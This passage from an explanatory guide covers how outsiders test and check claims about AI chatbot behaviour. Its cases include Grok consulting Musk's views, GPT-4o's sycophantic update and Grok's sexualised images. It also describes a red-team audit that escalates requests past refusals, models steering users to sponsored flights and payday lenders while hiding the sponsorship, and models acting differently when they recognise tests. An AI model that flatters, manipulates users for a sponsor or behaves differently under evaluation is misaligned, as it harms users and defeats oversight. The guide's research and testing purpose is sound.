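*AgentSeal*, an outside audit of the same 731 tasks, found public copies of material from 234 of them. It could not date the copies, which might have appeared after a model's training data ended, so it treats them as evidence that the answers were available, not that any model trained on them. Only 12 tasks had text that directly matched material in the training collections it checked. Someone who did not distinguish between these findings could accuse a company of contamination on about a third of the benchmark, with direct evidence for less than 2%.

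Even if a model never saw a benchmark's answers, its score may not support the claim a company makes with it. METR paid maintainers of the software in SWE-bench to review fixes that AI agents had written, mixed with the original human fixes. The maintainers judged that many of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. A company that uses pass rates to estimate how much software work a model can do alone may therefore overestimate it.

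## Testing for undisclosed model behaviour

Benchmarks cover only behaviour that someone thought to test. Users come across other behaviour by accident, often in a single strange reply. Finding out how common that behaviour is and what triggers it takes more careful testing.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked xAI's new Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. His video of the session shows the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", followed by references to 29 of Musk's posts and the answer "Israel". Howard wrote that Grok 4 didn't do this when asked about less sensitive topics, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*.

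Willison (2025), in *Grok*, repeated the question from his own account and published the exact prompt, the type of account he used and a link to the session. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison also reported a counterexample, in which another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

The most useful evidence came from changing a few words in the question. A user called wasted_alpha noticed that "who should one support" gave a very different result from "who do you support". When Willison tried the "should one" wording, Grok exceeded the one-word limit with a long answer that included a table comparing the two sides. This suggested that asking for Grok's own opinion triggered the search for Musk's views. Grok's system prompt, which it readily printed, did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok searched for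 Musk's views because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt saying that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and published the change.

Willison reported only one run of each wording, so chance could have produced the difference between them. A fluke was unlikely, however, because other users had found similar searches on abortion and immigration, The Decoder reported. Even after xAI confirmed the behaviour, nobody outside the company knew how often it happened.

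### Designing a matched test

A proper test keeps the product, account type and options fixed. Each run should use a new conversation with memory turned off, because earlier messages can change the answer. The investigator also has to decide what to do when the product switches to another model. Claude Code recorded switches from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to tell the two models' answers apart. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone and others measured the product as customers received it. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things.

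The investigator then writes pairs of prompts that differ in one feature. To test for flattery, for example, they could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the ratings. Several plans are better than one, since the result for a single plan may depend on its wording. Alternating the two versions also helps, because a model update halfway through the test will then affect both equally.

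An investigator needs to set the scoring rule before collecting replies. For Grok, the rule could have been "the session contains a search for Musk's name or account". Without a rule, an investigator who expects to find a behaviour will tend to count borderline replies as examples of it. Preferably, the person scoring the replies should not know which prompt produced them. The investigator should keep every transcript so that others can count the sessions in which the behaviour did not appear and apply a different rule if they disagree with the original.

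### How many trials are enough

If a behaviour appears in a share p of replies, the probability of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. An investigator who sees no examples in 100 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, but only for prompts like the ones tested.

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to find a rare behaviour. If it occurs once in 1,000 replies, 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

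Comparing two prompts takes more trials as the difference between them gets smaller. The figures below assume a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

| Rate with one prompt | Rate with the other | Replies needed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Very large differences can be detected with far fewer runs. Ten might have been enough to show whether the wording affected how often Grok searched for Musk's views. If it had done so in all five runs with one wording and none of five with the other, chance alone would produce such a split less than 1% of the time.

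### Why users find what test suites miss

Users collectively see far more replies than a company checks in testing, so they are more likely to encounter rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million replies, a company that tests 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day will produce it about 100 times a day.

As with the ChatGPT downgrades, their reports don't show how often a fault occurs, because people rarely post about conversations that went normally. Once a screenshot of a fault becomes popular, people also start trying to reproduce the fault.

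Users also notice behaviour that a company didn't think to measure, even when it is common. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained that it had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

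OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released the update because it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

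A trial that measures whether users like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often enjoy it. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had too little detail. Outsiders who had saved replies from before the update could still have compared them with the new ones.

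### Counting the images Grok posted

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok's public account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Because Grok posted the results publicly, outsiders could calculate what share of its images were sexualised.

Three groups estimated the share of Grok's images that were sexualised. Bouchaud (2026) reports AI Forensics' estimate in *Grok Unleashed*, and Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report the *New York Times* estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes the estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH).

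| Count | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering by content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

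The estimates are closer than they seem. Bouchaud found that 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. Those images made up about 43% of the whole sample, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition included sexual positions and fluids as well as underwear and swimwear.

The newspaper applied its share to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day. A separate count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh fits this fairly well. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or about 160,000 in total, over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January.

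With samples this large, labelling errors matter more than sampling error. The sampling error on CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point, but AI models helped label the images in all three studies. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which would leave an uncertainty of up to 10 points. The *New York Times* reporters also checked a selection of images.

Rare categories need closer checking. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and, by extrapolation, estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud manually checked the 2% of images that the labelling model had classified as showing people aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

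None of these studies measured how often Grok refused, because they started from the images it had posted. They also couldn't establish consent for each picture. Reuters counted requests instead and found 102 attempts to undress people in ten minutes, DW reported. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% of them for images of women. The centre had selected abusive requests, so its sample can't show what share of all requests were abusive.

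X restricted image generation to some paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. A repeat of Bouchaud's study found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's own website and app could still generate far more explicit images, so testing only the account on X would have made the fix look more complete than it was.

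### The McGill audit of four chatbots

Most chatb
ot conversations are private, so outsiders have to send the requests themselves. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill. The researchers, all at McGill University, used ten harmful requests in English and French, with up to three runs of each. They tested all four apps from new accounts, and also tested the API for each except Meta AI.

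In each run, one AI model played a user who started innocently and gradually pushed for the harmful content. Another model, from a company outside the audit, scored the replies from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 or more counted as full compliance. Human editors reviewed scored transcripts.

The chatbots produced the harmful content in full in 145 of 420 conversations, or 35%, but the rate varied widely. Through the API, ChatGPT and Gemini each complied in 62% of runs and Claude Haiku in 2%. In the apps, Gemini complied in 67% of runs, ChatGPT in 38% and Meta AI in 5%.

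With about 60 runs per system, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of at least 12 points. The gap between Claude Haiku and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini's app and API could easily be due to chance. Results for a single request are much less certain. Gemini's app gave harmful details about an overdose in 2 of 6 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 78%. Claude Haiku never complied in English, but with 30 runs its true rate could still be as high as 10%.

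The automated user was persistent and knew how to get around refusals, so the 35% doesn't estimate what happens to people who ask naively. Steel and colleagues also couldn't explain why ChatGPT's app did better than its API. The app mostly answered with GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes with GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, so the gap could come from the app's safeguards, the models or both. The researchers reached the APIs through the intermediary OpenRouter, which could also have made the results differ from those of the companies' own services.

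### Reproducing a study of sponsored recommendations

A scoring fault can be mistaken for a discovery about the model. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found three such faults while repeating an experiment by Wu and others (not the reseller study, whose first author is also named Wu). In the experiment, a system prompt tells the model it works for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A user then asks for a flight, and the model can recommend a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700.

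Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the test from the paper's description. Their results differed greatly from the published ones, for reasons unrelated to the models' advice.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The judge model had a limit of 64 tokens and used them all on hidden reasoning | A sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of roughly 65% |
| Some models' answers arrived in a different data field | The program saved empty replies and never judged them |
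| The judge read the model's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and counted the sponsorship as disclosed | A concealment rate of 3% instead of roughly 96% |

The researchers noticed the faults because they could compare their results with published figures. A hobbyist testing something new has no such figures, and so should check a few dozen raw replies against their scores before trusting any total.

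With the faults fixed, Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of 12 models and stored every reply. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 recommended it in 61% of trials, fairly close to the original result of about 70%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, down from about 71% in the original. They think the most likely reason for the drop is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the GPT-4o name. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' average fell to 1%.

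In another experiment, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. A keyword search found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, but it also counted replies that mentioned payday loans only to warn against them. The researchers estimated this error rate at below 2% after reading 30 replies, but finding no errors in 30 only rules out a rate above about 10%. Even at a 10% error rate, the models would have promoted the lenders in about 90% of trials.

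These experiments show that many models will follow a commercial instruction at the user's expense, but not that any travel site or chatbot company has given such an instruction.

### Answers weakened without notice

A slightly weakened answer is harder to detect than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary mistake. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced in the system card that it had placed hidden restrictions on "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train leading models. In the original passage, which Willison (2026) quotes and Anthropic has since replaced, the company wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would make Claude less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic,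 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Ready (2026) drew attention to the passage the same day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. He objected that a developer who got bad advice about an AI component could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. He put the share of developers affected at 0.03%, but Anthropic's figure was for traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that others worried the restrictions would hinder academic research.

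Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguards visible. It explained, as quoted by Willison (2026), that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner. According to the revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safeguards now work like Fable's filters for cybersecurity and biology.

The critics learned of the restrictions from the card and would have had great difficulty finding them without that disclosure. With 0.03% of traffic affected, an investigator would need to send about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of triggering the restrictions at least once, and would then have to recognise the affected request.

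An investigator would do better with a targeted test, using programming tasks that a computer can mark. Half would be described as work on a leading language model and half as work on, say, a weather model. If the safeguard cut the success rate on the language-model tasks from 60% to 50%, detecting the drop would take about 390 tasks with each description. Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the company intended it, because the model might just be worse at one kind of work.

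### When models recognise a test

Another weakness of outside tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples. Apollo later found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the drop could mean either that the model recognised fewer tests or that its recognition had become harder to see.

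Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always mention it. The model reasoned about being graded less often in deployment settings. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which limits what an outside investigator can prove with a clean result. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 prompts that look like tests, the upper bound of 0.1% applies only to such prompts. The investigator can check for a difference by making the same request in two forms, once as a bare question and once inside a realistic task with files and earlier messages. Different results would show that the bare question was a poor guide to ordinary use. They wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the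 test, since the extra material could also change its answer.

Saved conversations from ordinary use avoid much of this problem because nobody set them up as a test. But people usually share the strange ones, so a fair estimate needs all of a user's sessions from a given period. The Grok image counts are unusually good evidence because the requests came from real users and outsiders could sample the results without relying on anyone to report them.

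## Judging whether a finding is true

Unlike the counts of Grok's images, most accusations reach readers as a post with a screenshot or two, so the first thing to check is what kind of evidence supports it.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A model's statements about itself | That the model produced those words | The model repeats its prompt or training data, or makes something up |
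| A screenshot | That an answer may have appeared once | Forgery, cropping, or one odd answer among many |
| Repeated outputs | That the behaviour is stable | A model can repeat an error, and testers can copy each other's flawed question |
| Logs and metadata | What the company's software recorded | The label is wrong, or outsiders misread it |
| Code that others can inspect | What the software is able to do | The code never runs, or runs only for some users |
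| Company confirmation | That the company accepts the finding | The company confirms only part of it and picks the explanation |

The order is only a guide. A careful experiment with a comparison group, such as Jain's sealed benchmark runs, is better evidence than an ambiguous log field.

In June 2024 a viral post on X seemed to expose a Russian troll account that had accidentally published a ChatGPT error message. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that someone had apparently written the message by hand. It wasn't valid JSON, the data format it imitated, and it got the model's name wrong. The original post had five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, so most people never saw the original.

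A forgery can also discredit a true finding. After the Claude Code leak, an image that looked like an Anthropic blog post circulated as evidence that the leak was an April Fools' joke. Lead Stories could not trace the image, and Anthropic told its fact-checkers that the leak was real (*Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, 2026).

Company confirmation is the strongest evidence because the company has the internal records and little reason to admit to a fault it didn't have, but it is often partial. In December 2025 a user complained that ChatGPT was showing ads. OpenAI replied that the item was a suggestion for a partner's app, but it also admitted that it "fell short" and switched the suggestions off, according to India TV (2025). This confirmed that the user had seen something real, but not that it was an ad.

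A company's denial is weaker evidence than its confirmation, especially when the denial comes early. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said on 11 April 2026 that the company had found no evidence for the strongest complaints about Claude's quality. Anthropic had fixed a memory bug in Claude Code only the day before and did not describe it publicly until 23 April.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

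A subscriber on Google's developer forum had selected Claude Opus 4.6 and complained in *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra* that the model called itself Claude Sonnet. One user replied, "I don't think this is true xD". Another user had asked about this in an earlier chat, and the model had replied that it might not know its own version and referred the user to the menu.

In a similar thread, *Model Mismatch*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model first called itself a version of Gemini. Others reported the same problem. One said that using Claude was reducing their Gemini allowance. This is better evidence because it comes from Google's accounting, although a billing error could also explain it. Google did not confirm a substitution in the thread.

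Models often get their own names wrong. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models (26%) misidentified themselves. In one well-known case, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, told users that OpenAI had developed it and gave them a link to OpenAI's site. People suspected that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT, while iFlytek blamed shared training data. Li and colleagues compared the confused models' text with text from other models and found large differences, so they attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. That seems likely for most of the models, although further training can also change how a copied model writes.

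Questions designed to confuse a model produce many more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures and put them to 16 models, in 90 or 120 conversations per model. Depending on the model, it directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5 but 11% for its successor, K2.6, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

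Direct questions can work better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. If a model calls itself Sonnet, that is therefore very weak evidence that it isn't Opus. It would be somewhat more surprising for a Claude model to call itself Gemini, though Google's own instructions to the model might have included that name.

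Models are no better at judging whether they have changed. During the complaints of April 2026, the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about them, and it answered that Anthropic had reduced its default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A model can't observe its own earlier settings, so Claude had probably found this claim on the web or made it up. A week later, Anthropic listed Claude Code and two related products as affected, but not claude.ai, the ordinary chat website.

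Repeating the conversation doesn't solve the problem. SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), a post by the security consultant Max Andreacchi, infers that a chat with Claude involves two instances of the model, one that talks to the user and has tools, and a hidden one that can only write text. Andreacchi repeated the test in separate chats and had Claude run code to check that it was exchanging messages with something else. Claude produced and interpreted the evidence in both checks. The later chats weren't fresh tests either, because he began them by mentioning the function that supposedly connected the two instances.

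Anthropic documents this function, window.claude.complete, and its existence is the only fact with support outside the conversations. It may explain nearly everything he found. If the function sends a prompt to Claude and returns the answer, calling it will reach "another Claude" with no tools and no memory of earlier calls. The exchanges were probably real, but they don't show that ordinary chats depend on a hidden second model.

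### The BridgeBench accusation

On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a set of tests called BridgeBench, announced on X that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED", meaning deliberately weakened. The model had ranked second on BridgeBench's hallucination test the week before, with 83.3% accuracy, but came tenth in a retest, with 68.3%. BridgeMind called this proof of "reduced reasoning levels" (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). The post spread widely among programmers who were already complaining about Claude.

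Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that this was "incredibly bad science". The earlier score came from 6 tasks and the new one from 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, Claude scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second, and most of that small drop came from a single made-up answer. BridgeMind hadn't repeated the runs to see how much the score varied by chance. A correction that readers on X attached to the post made the same points.

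The figures support Calcraft. If Claude scored 85.4% on the 6 old tasks and 68.3% on all 30, it averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones, so the new tasks were much harder. Six tasks are also far too few. If each task is either right or wrong and a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 6 tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points, larger than the whole reported drop. (BridgeMind and Calcraft give different figures for the earlier run, 83.3% and 87.6%, so they may have used different measures.)

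Calcraft refuted BridgeMind's argument, but he didn't show that Claude was unchanged, and Claude Code had in fact become worse that spring. Even apart from its statistical errors, BridgeMind's retest is not early evidence of that decline, because Anthropic had fixed two of the three confirmed faults by 10 April and did not introduce the third until 16 April.

### How often a positive test is right

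Even a good statistical test flags some honest providers, and if few providers cheat, most of the flagged ones may be honest. Suppose that 2% of providers substitute models. An investigator uses a test with a power of 0.69, which *API-TAIL* reached in one setting, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Among 1,000 providers, the expected numbers are:

| | Cheating | Honest | Share of flags that are right |
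|---|---|---|---|
| All providers | 20 | 980 | |
| Flagged by one test | 13.8 | 49 | 22% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 9.5 | 2.5 | 80% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after a positive = odds before × (power ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds of cheating before the test are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. One positive result multiplies them by 13.8, which gives about 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 22%. A second independent positive result multiplies the odds by 13.8 again. A negative result lowers the probability of cheating from 2% to about 0.7%.

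The answer depends heavily on the 2%, which is an assumption. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. If a quarter of such endpoints really substitute models, a single positive from the test in the example is right 82% of the time. An accusation against an unknown reseller therefore needs less evidence than the same accusation against a provider from a group that rarely cheats.

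The false-alarm rate matters just as much. In the setting where API-TAIL had a power of 0.69, it flagged each of the 17 ordinary honest endpoints at most 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a single positive result would be correct about 88% of the time even if only 2% of providers cheat. But investigators rarely know the rate so precisely. Fang and colleagues had no false alarms in 16 trials on genuine endpoints, which only rules out a rate above about 17%.

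Running the same test again usually adds much less than the table suggests, because the settings that caused an honest provider's first false alarm will probably cause another. With long replies, API-TAIL nearly always flagged the provider that adds its own system prompt. If all 49 false alarms come from honest providers with settings like that, and the test flags them every time, then 9.5 cheating providers and all 49 honest ones will have two flags after two rounds. A provider with two flags would then have a 16% chance of cheating, down from 22% after one flag.

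A second test is useful only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Fang and colleagues ask about obscure facts on which the official model always gives the same answer, often a wrong one, and check whether the suspect model gives that answer too. Their test depends on the model's factual knowledge, while API-TAIL depends on how predictable the model's wording is. Both tests could still share a cause of error, but an added prompt that changes a model's style is less likely to change the year it gives for an obscure event.

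### What happened, what caused it and whether it was intended

Many accusations combine a claim about what happened with claims about the cause and the company's intent. Zhang and colleagues separate these claims in their study of resellers. They treat a lower score only as a sign that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. They report evidence of model substitution only if the endpoint's answers match those of a specific other model, and they say that even a match doesn't establish the operator's intent.

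Outsiders have mostly been right about what happened, but much less often about why. Willison apparently blamed the wrong lines of Grok's prompt for its antisemitic posts, and Vanik's report misleadingly linked Claude Code's decline to hidden reasoning. In the spring of 2026, many users noticed Claude telling them to go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. They suspected a wellbeing feature or an attempt to save computing power, but Fortune (2026) judged both unlikely.

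Outside investigators often cannot see what causes the behavior they find. On 28 April 2026 Barron Roth, an engineer at Google, noticed that OpenAI's Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code. According to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI explained two days later that the habit went back to GPT-5.1 and came from rewards used in training, which Roth could not see.

Outsiders have been better at identifying causes when they could read the code or change one thing at a time. Willison compared two wordings of a question and then correctly guessed why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

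Intent is even harder to establish, because people tend to infer it from a motive, and a company can have a motive without acting on it. Fortune reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April, and in late March the company tightened its usage limits at busy times. These facts made it reasonable to suspect a shortage of computing power, but they didn't show that Anthropic had weakened its models to save it, and the company denied doing so.

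Outside investigators can sometimes work out why a company did something. Thereallo inferred the purpose of Claude Code's hidden marker from the list of domains it checked, and Anthropic confirmed it. More often, the public has only the company's own explanation, as when xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

### Outcomes of well-known cases

In the table, "confirmed" means that the company or independent measurements supported the main claim about what happened. It doesn't cover everything the accusers said about causes or motives.

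| Claim | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cropping favoured white faces | Swapped photos, then Twitter's own test | Partly confirmed |
| Google broke its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Archived pages and dates | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI broke its safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own documents | Unresolved |
| Bing had secret rules and the codename Sydney | The same text from two students | Confirmed |
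| Grok 3 had orders to ignore some sources critical of Musk and Trump | A prompt that anyone could print | Confirmed |
| Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated chats | Public replies | Confirmed |
| Anthropic trained Claude on a document about its character | Ten nearly identical extractions | Confirmed |
| Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 | An identifier in network traffic | Confirmed |
| Reflection 70B's API passed requests to Claude | Tokenizer behaviour | Unresolved |
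| ChatGPT moved some harmless chats to a safety model | Message metadata | Confirmed |
| ChatGPT Pro subscribers got a smaller model | Message metadata | Partly confirmed |
| Claude Code hid a marker in its requests | Client code | Confirmed |
| Claude Code got worse in early 2026 because it reasoned less | Session logs | Partly confirmed |
| Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena | Published match-ups | Confirmed |
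| Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions | A rumour | Unresolved |
| OpenAI had access to FrontierMath answers | Old versions of a paper and a second-hand report | Confirmed |
| Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions | Shared sessions | Confirmed |
| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users | Users' conversations | Confirmed |
| Grok posted sexualised images on a large scale | Three samples of public posts | Confirmed |
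| Codex kept mentioning goblins | Coding sessions | Confirmed |
| Codex got steadily worse in 2025 | Users' complaints | Partly confirmed |
| ChatGPT showed ads | A viral post | Partly confirmed |
| BridgeBench proved that Anthropic had weakened Claude | Two runs with different tasks | Refuted |
| Claude's chats depend on a hidden second Claude | Claude's own statements | Unresolved |
| Antigravity replaced Claude with Gemini | The model's own statements | Unresolved |
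| Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse in 2024 | Users' impressions | Unresolved |

On the 2025 Codex complaints, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Anthropic said it had changed neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the system that runs it (The Decoder), and nobody has shown otherwise.

Half of the 26 claims were confirmed and only one was refuted, but that is not a success rate, because confirmed accusations get news coverage and people remember them. A false one usually gets a few doubtful replies and is forgotten, and hardly anyone formally refutes it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accusations are true. If half of the true ones and 1% of the false ones become well known, that makes 50 true accusations and 9 false ones. About 85% of the well-known accusations would then be true, compared with 10% of all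 accusations.

Measuring the true success rate of accusations would require recording them before anyone knows the outcome and following up every one. No study appears to have done this. Willison, who has followed complaints about declining model quality for years, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that they often turn out to be unfounded. He was writing about an exception, in which a faulty update made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours.

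### Complaints about models that never changed

The closest thing to a measurement is a study of how people judge quality. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of fixed model versions, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

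The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often as before, so they could still tell good answers from bad ones. Voters whose votes spanned at least a month became harsher, and people who started later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI in general improved. Axios also raised this explanation during the Claude complaints.

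Harder prompts could explain part of the rise. The trend barely changed when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, length and difficulty, but they didn't have the text of the prompts. The votes also came from people who enjoy comparing models, and the study didn't examine any public accusations. It shows that complaints will grow even if a company changes nothing, but it doesn't show what share of them are wrong.

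Companies and hosts do change models as well. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 likely changes, found by checking 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. All but three affected models with open weights, whose users might have expected them to stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues had no record of the true changes to compare with, but Together AI's changelog confirmed one change, and another entry in it may correspond to two more.

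The timing of complaints can help show whether a product got worse or users' standards rose. Standards rise slowly, by a point or two a month on Chatbot Arena, so they can't easily explain why many people notice a difference on the same day, or why one account gets worse answers than another. A blind comparison of new answers with ones saved while the product worked well also helps, because the same person judges both by the same standard.

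## Publishing a finding, the legal risks and how companies respond

Someone with a well-tested finding can tell the company first, publish immediately, or go to a journalist. The choice depends mainly on what other people could do with the information.

If strangers could use a flaw to cause harm, for example by reading other customers' chats, the finder should tell the company before publishing. Security researchers customarily report such a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company repairs it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers had no shared routine and disagreed about whether to warn a company in advance and how much of their method to publish.

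Evidence that a company's statement is misleading is better published quickly. Nobody can use the news that Composer 2 runs on Kimi K2.5, for example, to attack a customer, and people who relied on the company's description can act on it. Warning the company long before publication also gives it time to change the evidence. Asking for comment a day or two before publishing, once the evidence is archived, is still worthwhile because the company may point to an innocent explanation, such as a documented usage limit.

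An investigator who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, despite the company's claim that it refuses, can publish the failure rate immediately and withhold the prompts that worked.

A journalist is most useful when the story depends on confidential sources or on an answer from the company. Google told Fortune's reporters that the missing Gemini model card was coming, and former OpenAI employees took their exit agreements to Vox. A person who takes a finding to a journalist gives up some control over its timing and wording.

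### Terms of service and account bans

The most likely penalty for an outside investigator is probably losing their account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users from reverse engineering its services, extracting output automatically or bypassing safety measures. Read literally, that covers taking apart an app or using a script to send ChatGPT 200 prompts and save the answers. The ban on reverse engineering applies only as far as the law allows, and separate business terms govern the API. OpenAI can suspend an account for breaching the terms, or if it decides that the account's use could cause risk or harm to anyone, including OpenAI. The user can appeal to its support team.

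Companies enforce such rules unevenly. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

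The evidence on how much research these rules prevent is weak. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among people who had done the research anyway, and they withheld most individual cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

### Computer-access and copyright law

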